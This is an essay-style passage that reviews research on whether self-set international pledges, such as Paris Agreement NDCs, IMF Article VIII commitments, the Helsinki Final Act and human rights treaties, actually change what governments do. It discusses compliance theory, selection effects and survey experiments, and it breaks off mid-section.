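# Do Self-Set International Pledges Change What Governments Do?

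## Why keeping a self-set pledge proves little

A self-set pledge is an international commitment in which each government decides what to promise, how much and by when, and other governments have no formal say. Governments have made such pledges on greenhouse gas emissions and, more recently, on the safety of advanced AI systems. Critics argue that a government free to write its own pledge will promise what it was going to do anyway. On this view, keeping the pledge shows only that the government knew its own plans, though governments usually present it as proof that the pledge worked. Whether such pledges have any effect depends on whether making one can change a government's plans.

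### Pledge and review under the Paris Agreement

The largest system of self-set pledges is the Paris Agreement of December 2015. It followed more than two decades in which governments negotiated legally binding rules on emissions while emissions rose steadily (Falkner 2016). Governments met in Copenhagen in 2009 to agree a successor to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, but the conference collapsed in acrimony. Kyoto had set precise, internationally negotiated targets for rich countries and none for developing countries. As a result, according to Keohane and Oppenheimer's *Paris* (2016), the United States refused to ratify, Canada came nowhere near its target and eventually withdrew, and China and India grew into major emitters without any limit on them. According to Milkoreit's *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, the Copenhagen Accord proposed that countries make their own pledges and submit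 them to review, an approach that negotiators forcefully rejected in 2009 but adopted six years later.

Under this arrangement, called pledge and review, governments announce their own commitments and then report on them for others to examine. The *Paris Agreement*, negotiated under the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), sets out the steps. Each party must prepare a climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and send it to a secretariat, which enters it in a public registry. Every five years the party must submit a new one, which should go further than the last. In between, it reports an inventory of its emissions and the information others need to track its progress. Technical experts review the report and identify areas for improvement, and the party then discusses its progress with the other parties. Since 2023 the parties have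 also had to assess every five years how far their combined efforts have brought them towards the agreement's temperature goals. A committee promotes compliance, but it must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way.

The Paris Agreement requires each party to have an NDC that it "intends to achieve" and to pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving it. No provision obliges the party to succeed, and Keohane and Oppenheimer stress that nothing binds a government even to carry out the plans in its NDC.

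Governments could submit whatever they liked in whatever format, so staying out would have been more embarrassing than taking part. By 15 December 2015 the secretariat had received 160 submissions covering 187 countries and 95 percent of global emissions. Because governments had so much freedom, their plans ranged from ones that would take real effort to ones close to business as usual. Keohane and Oppenheimer rated Russia's as neither ambitious nor specific. China's was specific, with a peak in emissions by 2030, but many observers in 2016 believed that Chinese emissions had already peaked in 2014. If they were right, China had promised something it had already done, but otherwise the pledge may have demanded a good deal. We can only tell which by forecasting what China would have done without the pledge.

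### Compliance without punishment

Some of the best-known research on treaties suggests that governments won't freely miss their NDCs, even though missing one brings no penalty. In the early 1990s a number of lawyers and political scientists argued that states mostly do what they have signed up to do, and that threats of punishment have little to do with it. Their critics named them the managerial school, because they wanted to treat a broken commitment as a problem to solve through consultation, technical help and better reporting.

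*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives three reasons why states usually keep their treaty commitments. Ministries lack the staff to recalculate costs and benefits every time a treaty applies, so officials follow the rule by default, and anyone who proposes to break it has to win over colleagues. Governments also accept, much as people do, that they ought to obey the law. And no one can bind a state without its consent, so a state need not sign a treaty that goes against its interests. When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes think the usual causes are vague wording, lack of capacity, and the long time that social and economic change takes. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide, for example, has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers. Chayes and Chayes consider wilful violation rare, and cite Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American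 foreign relations, which found only forty theoretically interesting cases of an inconvenient commitment where compliance was seriously in question.

They made a more modest claim than people often attribute to them. They did not think anyone could measure the general level of compliance. Iraq, for example, had invaded Iran and Kuwait but had always respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no clear way to score that record. They treated the tendency to comply as a working assumption, useful for people who want to improve treaties. They also distinguished compliance from success. The members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

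Not all of this applies to NDCs. Governments feel less legal obligation to reach a target when the law does not require them to. Bureaucratic habit could still have an effect, and the point about interests applies more strongly, since a government that writes its own commitment has even less reason to write one it dislikes.

### The orchestra objection

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed with most of the managerial school's description but rejected the lesson it drew. In their example, a school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching do any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, and to fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. She counts few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste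 of money. But she has ignored the difficulty of the music. An orchestra short of rehearsals will choose Haydn over Mahler because it can still play Haydn quite well.

States also choose their treaties from an enormous range of possible ones, and they seldom spend years negotiating a text that they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean either that states keep whatever they sign or that they sign only what is easy to keep. Keohane's forty cases in two centuries fit both explanations.

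Downs and colleagues looked for treaties that required a lot with little enforcement, and found few. SALT II, the 1979 arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, cut missile launchers and bombers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both sides were already planning. Most of the reductions in ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on those chemicals. This second example is weaker than it looks, because companies and governments may have cut early because they expected a treaty. Where cooperation did grow more demanding, as in world trade and European integration, enforcement grew with it. Downs and colleagues acknowledge cases that fit their argument poorly, among them the treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe and cut strategic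 arsenals. These required large reductions with little enforcement, but they coincided with the end of the Soviet system, and it is hard to say what the Soviet government would have done without them.

### Why deeper commitments need more punishment

The same article models why states without strong enforcement would limit themselves to easy commitments. Two countries each set a tariff on the other's goods. With no treaty, both charge 100 percent. A treaty lowers both tariffs by the same proportion, and both countries gain. In any single period, though, each country does better still by raising its own tariff while the other's stays low. The only deterrent is the prospect that the other country will respond by abandoning the treaty for some number of periods, during which both tariffs return to 100 percent.

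Write C for what a country gets in one period when both keep the treaty, D for what it gets in the period when it cheats, and N for what it gets in a period without a treaty. Downs and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95, which means that a benefit one period from now is worth 95 percent of the same benefit today. If punishment lasts n periods, the treaty holds as long as

D − C ≤ (C − N) × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

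The left side is the one-off gain from cheating, and the right side is what the cheater loses during the punishment. The sum in the second bracket is about 1.85 for two periods of punishment and 19 for permanent punishment. No threat can therefore deter a country whose gain from cheating is more than 19 times its per-period benefit from the treaty.

As tariff cuts deepen, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In the quadratic payoff function in the paper's appendix, the gain from cheating rises with the square of the cut, while the benefit of a small cut rises roughly in proportion to its size. A treaty that lowers tariffs by 5 percent, from 100 to 95, survives if cheaters face two periods of punishment. Larger cuts need longer punishment. At a cut of 37.19 percent, which leaves tariffs at about 63, even endless punishment is only just enough, and no treaty that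 cuts further can last.

The figures depend on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues chose, and different payoffs would move the ceiling. Their main result is that deeper cuts need heavier punishment, which holds only where each side is tempted to cheat. Some agreements settle a coordination problem, such as which side of the road to drive on, where nobody gains by deviating. Downs and colleagues concede that if most important treaties were of this sort, their argument "fizzles". Climate policy probably is not. Keohane and Oppenheimer liken it to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does better by leaving the costly work to others.

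For the Paris Agreement, n is zero because its review process is not allowed to punish anyone. That makes the right side of the inequality zero, so in the model governments keep only the pledges they have nothing to gain by breaking, and break any more ambitious ones.

Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate goals*, however, suggests that binding commitments tempt diplomats to weaken the text until every country can easily comply, whereas a government that faces no penalty can take a risk. In its survey, policy experts and scientists rated the boldest national climate pledges as also the most credible, with the European Union's at the top. This counts against the fear that governments announce ambitious targets with no intention of meeting them. It does less to answer the objection that governments pledge only what they had already decided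 to do, because the experts judged boldness relative to a country's economic strength, and a pledge can be bold by that measure without adding anything to existing plans.

### Depth, effect and compliance

To keep these questions apart takes four terms. The baseline is what a government would have done had it made no pledge. Depth is how far the pledge, if kept, would move the government from its baseline. Effect is the difference between what the government did and its baseline. Compliance means doing at least what the government pledged, whatever the baseline. For emissions, where lower is better:

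- depth = baseline − pledged level
- effect = baseline − outcome
- compliance: outcome no higher than the pledged level

Downs and colleagues use "depth" in almost exactly this sense. They propose estimating the baseline from conditions when states signed or from the trend in the years before. They rightly call both methods crude, because nobody ever observes a baseline.

Suppose that a country would emit 80 units in some future year if it made no pledge. Here are three things that could happen.

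| Pledge | Outcome | Depth | Kept? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 80 | −5 | yes | 0 |
| 70 | 74 | 10 | no | 6 |
| 85 | 76 | −5 | yes | 4 |

In the first row, which is the Haydn case, the government promises less than it was already going to do, does what it was going to do, and reports success. In the second row it promises a real cut and misses by 4 units, but still emits 6 units less than it would have without the pledge. A table of compliance rates would list this country as the only failure of the three, although its pledge cut emissions the most. The Brookings commentary raises a similar concern, that analysts will mistake honest attempts that fell short for wilful non-compliance.

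The pledge in the third row is as empty as the one in the first, but it led to something at home, perhaps a campaign, a new law or a change of mind among ministry officials, that brought emissions down to 76. Anyone who believes that self-set pledges matter even when governments make them easy to meet has to believe that cases like this happen often enough to make a difference.

An outsider sees only a pledge of 85 and an outcome of 76, and cannot tell the third case from a recession. If a recession had closed the factories, the country would have emitted 76 without any pledge, so the pledge would have had no effect. A pledge can also raise emissions. A government may use an easy pledge to justify relaxing a policy it would otherwise have kept, and emit 83 while still meeting the pledge.

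Effect minus depth equals the pledged level minus the outcome, which is the margin by which the government beat its pledge. This margin is zero or more for a government that complies, so compliance proves only that the effect was at least as large as the pledge's depth. That would be valuable to know about a pledge known to be deep, but keeping a pledge of 85 against a baseline of 80 shows only that the effect was no worse than −5. If governments choose pledges they can easily keep, most pledges will be like this one, and we can learn almost nothing from a record of kept promises.

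Even if keeping a pledge proves little, the pledge may still have had an effect. To conclude that it had none, one must also assume that a pledge can work only as a constraint, by making a government do what the text demands and no more. The tariff model makes this assumption. Each country's payoffs stay the same throughout, and a treaty matters only by deterring a country from acting on them. Chayes and Chayes saw that this assumption was the point in dispute. They conceded that if interests are fixed, saying that states sign only what suits them adds little to the view that states merely follow their interests. But they thought that interests change as ministries argue for months over a national position, and that by the end some ministries want something different from what they wanted at the start.

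Downs and colleagues come close to granting this. Changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas, they write, have inspired more cooperation and compliance than all dispute resolution and enforcement combined. They set these causes aside because nobody knew how to turn them into a strategy, whereas people do know something about punishment. So the question is whether making a shallow pledge can affect any of those causes. Keohane and Oppenheimer expected the Paris Agreement's success to depend on whether domestic groups could use it as leverage against their own governments. They thought it could also fail, with governments carrying on as usual and using the agreement to protect their reputations.

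Scholars and campaigners have proposed several ways a pledge with no depth might still have an effect. Voters, campaigners and courts may use the promise to press their own government (domestic mobilization). A parliament may write the pledge into a statute that outlasts the ministers who made it, or officials at home may take a leader's promise abroad as an order. A shared target can become a focal point, a publicly known goal that governments and investors adopt because each expects the others to. Reporting and review may spread know-how. Advocates of experimentalist governance hope for this from a system that sets broad goals, lets local bodies choose the means, compares the results and revises both the goals and the means. Officials may come to follow the standard because they think it right or normal (norm internalization). An empty first pledge may also lead to a fuller one later. This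 could happen through a ratchet, the expectation that each new commitment will be stronger than the last. It could also happen through a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the specific duties to later protocols.

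## What tests of non-binding goals have found

To test any of these mechanisms, a researcher has to estimate the baseline. Comparing governments that made a promise with governments that didn't is unreliable because governments choose whether to make one. Political scientists debated this problem in the case of a promise about currency.

### Article VIII: constraint or screening

Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which commits them, among other things, to keep their current accounts free of restrictions. This means that residents can get foreign currency to pay for imports, and foreigners who earn the local currency through trade can use it or move it abroad. Article VIII is legally binding and the same for every country, so it is not a self-set pledge. But each government chooses whether and when to sign, and the IMF neither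 rewards those that sign nor punishes those that stay out.

In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons studied up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had signed a commitment not to restrict their current accounts did so anyway in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, about 26 percent. Countries that had not signed imposed restrictions in 1,326 of 1,746, about 76 percent. After allowing for the economic conditions she could measure, Simmons estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She thought that governments signed to reassure markets and then risked their reputation if they broke the commitment.

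Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) pointed out that the IMF usually urges a country to sign only after it has lifted most or all of its restrictions. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the four years before they signed. After she controlled for measured conditions, countries in those four years behaved no differently from countries that had already signed. Even countries still far from signing had fewer restrictions than countries that never signed. Suppose a country's leaders adopt the IMF's economic views, free the currency, and sign a few years later. Simmons's method would attribute the freed currency to the signature rather than to the leaders' change of views, because no dataset records such changes.

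Von Stein dealt with this problem by modelling the decision to sign together with the behaviour that followed. She used one equation for whether a country signs, another for whether a signatory restricts its current account, and a third for whether a non-signatory does. Each equation has a leftover term for everything she couldn't measure. She then estimated ρ, the correlation between the leftover terms for signing and restricting. If ρ is zero, the unmeasured causes don't bias the ordinary method. If ρ is negative, unmeasured causes that make governments more likely to sign also make them less likely to restrict, so the ordinary method overstates the treaty's effect. She found a ρ of −0.53 for signatories, which was statistically significant, and −0.34 for non-signatories, which was not.

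To estimate the effect of signing Article VIII, von Stein took an average non-signatory and calculated its chance of imposing restrictions twice, first with the equation for non-signatories and then with the one for signatories. Signing lowered the chance by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without restrictions, and by almost nothing from the second year on. She concluded that Article VIII mostly works as a screen, because getting to the point of signing takes enough effort to put off governments that would not comply.

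In the same issue, Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government signs because it means to comply. When unforeseen trouble comes years later, it tries harder than a non-signatory to avoid restrictions because it has staked its reputation. They also thought governments might lift restrictions early because they were planning to sign, in which case Simmons's original estimate was too low. Von Stein had considered this and found it unlikely, partly because countries became more likely to restrict again in the years after signing, when a government protecting its reputation should be most careful.

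Simmons and Hopkins then reran von Stein's model with ρ fixed at zero, which assumes that unmeasured causes don't matter. One year after a country's last restriction, the estimated effect of signing was 16.4 points, compared with 12.9 when they let ρ vary as von Stein had. So selection explained only 3.5 points of a drop from 27 to 13. Most of the rest came from how each model allowed for the time since a country's last restriction, and some from a change of statistical function. With von Stein's treatment of time, Simmons's own model gave about 12 points without any correction for selection. They also argued that von Stein's estimates were unsound because one of her variables predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes this kind of model break down.

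As an alternative, they matched each signatory with a similar country that did not sign. They found 66 six-year periods in which a country signed in the fifth year. They then chose matches from 1,634 periods without a signature, picking those with the same record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. To capture political will, they included signs of it in other policies, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their matches. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

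Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge that matching only controls for measured causes. They could also find good matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, because most countries that did not sign were too unlike those that did. They and von Stein agree that signatories differ from other countries before they sign. The exchange leaves open the size of the treaty's own effect, but even von Stein's model shows some effect in the first year. A later matching study by the political scientist Warren and co-authors found that the effect of signing depends on whether the government has since shifted to the left or right.

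The selection problem is worse for self-set pledges because a government writing an NDC chooses what to promise as well as whether to promise it, while an IMF member could only choose whether to accept a fixed promise. Simmons and Hopkins's argument for constraint is also weaker for these pledges. They trace a signatory's reputational stake to the legal principle that states must keep their treaties, and that principle does not oblige a government to reach its NDC target.

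### From 696 agreements to two

In their working paper *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) study international aspirational goals, which they define as specific, ambitious long-term policy objectives that appear in agreements between states but create no legal obligation. They aimed to cover every international environmental agreement, and narrowed the list in steps.

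| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| All international environmental agreements, on 73 issues | 696 agreements |
| Contains a challenging objective | 371 agreements |
| The objective is specific and ambitious | 204 agreements |
| No specific, binding target serves the same end | 93 agreements |
| Agreements grouped by issue | 18 groups |
| Global or regional in scope | 8 groups |
| Costly policy change followed the goal | 3 groups |
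| The goal may have influenced the change | 2 groups |

Researchers excluded 111 agreements with binding targets because nobody could separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the obligation. They counted policy change only when governments set up ways of measuring progress and adopted costly policies that they would probably not have adopted otherwise, whether or not they reached the goal.

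Benveniste and colleagues found no such change in five of the eight groups. In 2002, Southeast Asian governments signed an agreement on haze from forest fires, but Indonesia, the dominant country in the region, did not ratify it until 2014, and the coordinating centre it called for did not open until 2023. More than 100 of the 186 parties to a plant protection convention signed in 1951 had not begun their required reporting by 2010. The other three of the five groups were fisheries, desertification and climate change before 2015.

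The three groups with costly changes were oil discharged from tankers, acid rain in Europe and the ozone layer. The 1973 oil agreement set the goal of eliminating intentional pollution of the sea. Governments later required tankers to carry expensive equipment, and shipowners almost all complied. Benveniste and colleagues traced the requirement to President Carter, who had threatened in 1977 to impose even stronger rules on every tanker entering an American port. Negotiators talked about equipment and hardly mentioned the goal. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss Carter's role and count the requirement as a success for the goal. That leaves acid rain and ozone, where stricter protocols followed a first, general agreement.

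### Which mechanisms survived

Benveniste and colleagues took six possible mechanisms from earlier research and checked whether events in each of the three groups had unfolded as expected under each mechanism.

- **Coordination between governments.** A goal shows each government what the others want, and can become a focal point for negotiations.
- **Expertise.** A goal condenses scientific and technical findings for governments that could not produce them on their own.
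- **Legitimacy.** Leaders accept the goal as right or appropriate, even where it conflicts with their interests.
- **Orchestration.** Cities, companies and other bodies adopt the goal voluntarily, without waiting for their governments.
- **Mobilization.** Campaigners, voters and parties use the goal to press a reluctant government.
- **Catalyzation.** The goal strengthens support in countries that are already keen. These countries move first and then bring others along through trade rules, aid or cheaper technology.

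Benveniste and colleagues rated mobilization and catalyzation as possible in the ozone case, and mobilization as marginal in the acid rain case. They rejected the other four mechanisms or thought them unlikely in all three groups. Even in the ozone case, they could not show that the goal was necessary, because new scientific findings and American commercial interests pushed in the same direction. They concluded that a goal can at most win over some undecided governments and groups when a large coalition already wants to act.

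*When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Stanford, 2025), the abstract of a talk Benveniste gave that October, reports the same counts. It adds that wealth, the cost of cutting pollution, political support at home and relative power explain more of the policy change than goals do.

### How much the study rules out

Benveniste and colleagues describe their result as an upper limit, because they counted every case in which they could not exclude an influence. That description is fair for goals that led to large, visible changes in policy. The study is less informative about pledges like those in the Paris Agreement, because it covers goals that governments set collectively. Benveniste and colleagues note that it is hard to show that a particular country has broken a global goal such as limiting warming to 1.5°C, and that campaigners can punish a government more easily when a goal is tied to its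 own actions. An NDC belongs to one country and often includes a number and a date, so it could be more useful to campaigners than any goal in the study. However, it could also be much easier to meet, since the study included only ambitious goals.

Some of the goals also seem vaguer than the study's own definition allows. One is to "combat desertification", and another is to prevent the spread of plant pests. If governments ignored these, we could infer little about how they would respond to a target of a 40 percent cut by 2030.

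Another limitation is that the study counts only costly policy. If a goal kept a government from weakening its pollution rules, the study would probably record no effect, because the government adopted no new policy. It would probably also miss the effect of a goal that changes what officials think is normal and so shapes policy twenty years later. Benveniste and colleagues also sometimes use poor outcomes as evidence, although by their own definition a government can make an effort and still miss its goal. Desertification has increased since governments signed the 1994 convention, but it might have increased more without it.

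The study also has no comparison group. Costly policy followed in three of eight groups, but the study doesn't show how often it followed on issues where governments set no such goal. Such a comparison would face the problem that von Stein identified, because governments do not set goals at random. Benveniste and colleagues found that weak agreement among governments tends to produce vague statements, and strong agreement binding targets. Aspirational goals fall in between, so their poor record may partly reflect how little governments agreed on to begin with.

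Given these objections, the study could have missed modest effects. It is still evidence against the claim that ambitious goals commonly transform policy, because it found only two weak candidates for such an effect among eight groups of agreements.

### The Paris temperature goal and the Sustainable Development Goals

Benveniste and colleagues treated the Paris Agreement separately. Policies in place by 2023 were on course to bring global emissions in 2030 about 10 billion tonnes below the 66 billion expected under 2010 policies. The timing is consistent with Paris having made a difference, and the 1.5°C goal has since become central to the demands of young climate activists. But Benveniste and colleagues thought it too soon to say whether the goal had changed policy or an existing movement had simply adopted it.

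Sprinz and Tørstad (2026), in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, are much more confident. After reviewing 72 journal articles, they write that the Paris Agreement has "undoubtedly" prompted a wave of national climate laws and net-zero targets. Benveniste and colleagues would treat a wave of laws after 2015 as a reason to investigate further, as with the tanker rules. Evidence that officials and legislators acted because of Paris would be stronger.

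Governments may also face social consequences for missing an aspirational goal even if they make some progress, contrary to what some earlier theorists expected. In *The Aspirational Politics of Global Net Zero*, Higham (2026) argues that this is true of the net-zero goal, because setting a goal makes it easier for actors to shift blame onto one another, and those blamed can suffer for it.

Governments sometimes assess the effects of their own agreements, but they have a stake in the results. Selin and Selin (2026), in *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement*, compared how the parties to seven environmental treaties evaluate their treaties, including how they decide whether a treaty caused the changes they observe. They found that these evaluations are political processes that the parties use to learn and to hold one another to account.

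The Sustainable Development Goals, which the members of the United Nations adopted in 2015, are the largest recent experiment with non-binding goals outside environmental treaties. In 2022 Frank Biermann and colleagues assessed the scientific evidence on the goals' political impact in *Nature Sustainability*. Benveniste and colleagues cite their assessment for the view that governing through goals has "limited political impact".

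## Voters and campaigners who hold governments to their promises

Domestic mobilization is one of the two mechanisms that Benveniste and colleagues could not rule out. In theory, it starts when a government makes a public promise. People who already wanted the policy can then hold the government to a standard it has accepted, and accuse it of breaking its word as well as of choosing badly. They gain allies who care more about kept promises, or about the country's reputation, than about the policy. Together they make doing nothing more damaging to the government, through lost votes, lawsuits or embarrassment, until it prefers to act. Foreign governments don't need to punish anyone, but people at home need enough freedom to organize, and the government needs something to lose.

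### The Helsinki Final Act

The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act, which the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost all other European states signed on 1 August 1975. The Soviet government wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders. In return it agreed to a principle on respect for human rights and to provisions on travel and family visits. Governments negotiated the text together, so it was not a self-set pledge, but like an NDC target it had no legal force. The signatories stated that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty.

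Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Helsinki Final Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a handful of other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected reports of abuses and sent them to the governments that had signed. Similar groups soon formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In January 1977 about 240 people in Czechoslovakia signed Charter 77, a declaration asking their government to respect the rights it had accepted at Helsinki and in two United Nations covenants. The American congresswoman Millicent Fenwick met Soviet dissidents in Moscow and then persuaded Congress to set up a commission to monitor the Final Act. American diplomats raised the cases of individual prisoners at later conferences in Belgrade and Madrid.

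For about ten years the communist governments mostly responded with repression. In 1978 a Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five years of internal exile. By September 1982 only three members of the Moscow group were still active and free, and they disbanded it. In Czechoslovakia, police interrogated people who had signed the charter, many lost their jobs, and the playwright Václav Havel spent almost four years in prison. Soviet policy on dissidents softened only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

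In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that the Final Act nevertheless helped to end communist rule. In his account it gave scattered dissidents a common cause and a foreign audience, made human rights a regular subject of East-West diplomacy, and influenced reformers inside the communist parties. There are other explanations for 1989. The Soviet economy had stagnated, Gorbachev refused to send troops to save his allies, and the largest opposition movement, Poland's Solidarity, grew out of strikes over prices and had the support of the Catholic Church.

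The Helsinki groups' use of the Final Act is easy to document, since they took their name and their demands from it. Their influence on Gorbachev's decisions, if any, is much harder to establish, because economic pressures pushed him the same way. Romania's government also signed the Final Act but faced little organized opposition, so the text alone was not enough. Charter 77 also relied on the United Nations covenants, which were binding, so its case doesn't isolate the effect of a non-binding promise.

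Moscow had a dissident movement for years before 1975. This fits an objection by the historian Samuel Moyn in *Simmons, social mobilization, and the civil rights movement*, a post on the journal *Humanity*'s website. He accepts that treaties have helped campaigners a little in some circumstances. But he thinks that strong movements have achieved great things without international law, and that studying treaties distracts from the question of how such movements form. On this view, a promise is useful only to people who are already organized, so the mechanism could still work, but only in countries and on issues with an active movement.

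### What studies of human rights treaties have found

Human rights treaties provide many more cases than Helsinki, because governments ratified them at different times and several organizations rate how governments treat their citizens. These treaties are legally binding, but almost nobody enforces them from outside. A government can answer a broken trade agreement with tariffs, but *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties* (Hathaway 2007) points out that no government would threaten to torture its own citizens because another government tortures its citizens. United Nations committees collect reports from the parties, but governments that fail to report usually face no consequence. If ratifying such a treaty changes anything, it probably does so through people inside the country, and a pledge might work the same way.

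The first large studies were discouraging. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference*, compared 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas of human rights law. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had slightly better practices than those that had not, but on torture the two groups were nearly indistinguishable. After she controlled for other influences on human rights, ratifying some treaties was associated with worse practices than expected. She suggested that ratifying a treaty can win a government credit for its stated position and so relieve the pressure on it to change.

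Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, reached a similar conclusion from data on government repression between 1976 and 1999. Governments often ratified human rights treaties for show and sometimes became more repressive afterwards, but countries whose citizens had more links to international civil society groups treated people better. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this pattern a "paradox of empty promises" and concluded that the worldwide acceptance of human rights helps campaigners even where their own government signed insincerely. However, citizens are freer to join international organizations in countries that are already less repressive, so lower repression may partly explain the links.

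It is unclear who would reward governments for ratifying treaties for show. In *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2012), Beth Simmons reports that she and Richard Nielsen found virtually no evidence that ratifying brought a country more foreign investment, trade or aid. The United States Department of State ignored ratifications in all 3,625 of its daily press briefings between 1991 and 2008. Simmons concludes that most governments ratify treaties they favour, and that a few ratify because their neighbours have, when they think they can get away with it.

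Simmons thought that earlier researchers had paid too little attention to where a treaty could work. Her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* treats citizens as weighing what they could gain by organizing against their chance of success. People in stable democracies could succeed but have little reason to organize, because they already have most of the rights. People in stable autocracies have strong reasons to organize but almost no chance of success. Partly democratic and transitional countries, where institutions are still changing, give people both a reason and a chance, and she found that ratification improved practices mainly there. She tested 118 variables and traced campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel and for women's rights in Japan and Colombia. She considers no single test decisive but finds them "pretty compelling" together.

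Hathaway reports that fully democratic countries that ratified the 1987 Convention against Torture had less torture than they would have had otherwise, while non-democratic ones had more. Hathaway and Simmons disagree about full democracies, but neither found that ratification helps in countries where the public has no hold over the government. Critics of the mobilization argument often object that groups need freedom to organize, and both sets of results support them. Simmons replies that partial freedom can be enough. Helsinki fits this only loosely, because the dissidents organized under governments that allowed almost no opposition, and most of them were punished for it.

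A government may also respond to campaigners by repressing them. Courtenay Conrad and Emily Hencken Ritter modelled this in a 2013 article, *Treaties, Tenure, and Torture*. In their model, a treaty encourages protest, which gives a leader more reason to repress, but it also makes lawsuits more likely, which gives the leader less reason to do so. Leaders who might soon lose power care most about the protest, while secure leaders care more about the courts. In data on the Convention against Torture, they found that ratification had no effect under insecure leaders and reduced repression under secure ones.

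### Selection, courts and changing standards

As with Article VIII, governments choose whether to join, and Hathaway argues that they consider enforcement when choosing. A democracy that tortures has reason to stay out because its own courts and voters might enforce the treaty, whereas an autocracy with the same record can join with little risk. Such democracies are common in her data, which contain 1,051 yearly observations of a democratic country with reported torture. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer, in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, also describe states with very bad records ratifying at rates similar to those with good ones. If Hathaway is right, the democracies that ratify are mostly ones that would have behaved well anyway, and a simple comparison makes the treaty look more effective in democracies than it is.

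Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2013 article. He used each country's record of joining or avoiding many treaties to estimate its general attitude towards such commitments, then compared countries with similar attitudes. The convention on discrimination against women still appeared to improve women's rights. For the Convention against Torture and the covenant on civil and political rights, he did not find enough evidence of an effect.

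In another article the same year, Lupu examined courts, which can enforce a treaty only when someone brings them evidence. A newspaper can easily show that the government has closed it, but a prisoner tortured in a cell usually can't prove it. Consistent with this, Lupu found that the covenant on civil and political rights improved respect for freedom of speech, association, assembly and religion, but he found no improvement in protection from torture, killing and disappearance. Broken emissions pledges may be easier to prove than torture, because governments publish inventories that outsiders can check.

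All these studies depend on ratings drawn from reports by Amnesty International and the Department of State. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that the writers of these reports have become stricter and have looked harder for abuses over time. A country whose behaviour stayed the same would then get worse scores each decade while ratifying more treaties, which could produce a false association between treaties and abuse. Fariss built a statistical model that let the rating standard change from year to year, using records of mass killings as a fixed reference. By this measure, respect for human rights has improved since about 1980, and in a later article he found that countries which ratify more treaties have better practices. His correction assumes that the records of killings did not themselves become more complete, which critics doubt. Still, his results weaken the early finding that ratification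 makes human rights practices worse.

These findings apply only partly to non-binding pledges. Like the treaties studied, pledges have no outside enforcement. But Lupu's result on free speech and the restraint on secure leaders that Conrad and Ritter describe both depend on judges applying the law. A pledge usually gives judges much less to apply, unless a legislature puts it into a statute or campaigners persuade a court to use it in a climate lawsuit.

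The more political parts of Simmons's theory, such as putting an issue on the agenda and giving groups something to rally around, may not need a treaty. Swaine (2012) raised this objection in *Ersatz Treaties*. He doubted that treaties were the only way, or even the best way, to shake up a country's politics, and suggested that constitutional provisions, statutes borrowed from abroad or texts with no legal force might do it as well. Simmons replied that international and domestic rules reinforce each other. Swaine's objection implies that the legal form is not essential, so pledges might also mobilize people. Nobody has tested this on pledges with data as broad as the data on treaties.

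### Survey experiments on the Paris Agreement

Survey experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher chooses at random who hears about a promise. Simmons asked respondents in the United States and Colombia whether their country should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. Half of them also read that the Convention against Torture, which their country had ratified, outlawed such abuse. The share answering yes rose from 56 to 67 percent in the United States and from 37 to 50 percent in Colombia. Her respondents were mostly academics and students, many of them at international relations conferences, so they may care more about treaties than the public does.

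*International commitments and domestic opinion* (Tingley and Tomz, 2020) reports three experiments on American adults in late 2018. In the first, 2,230 people read about a future in which the United States either joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 percent within ten years, or refused to join and made no pledge. They then chose between pairs of policies. Cutting emissions by 25 percent would cost the average household $32 a month, cutting them by 10 percent would cost $10, and doing nothing would be free.

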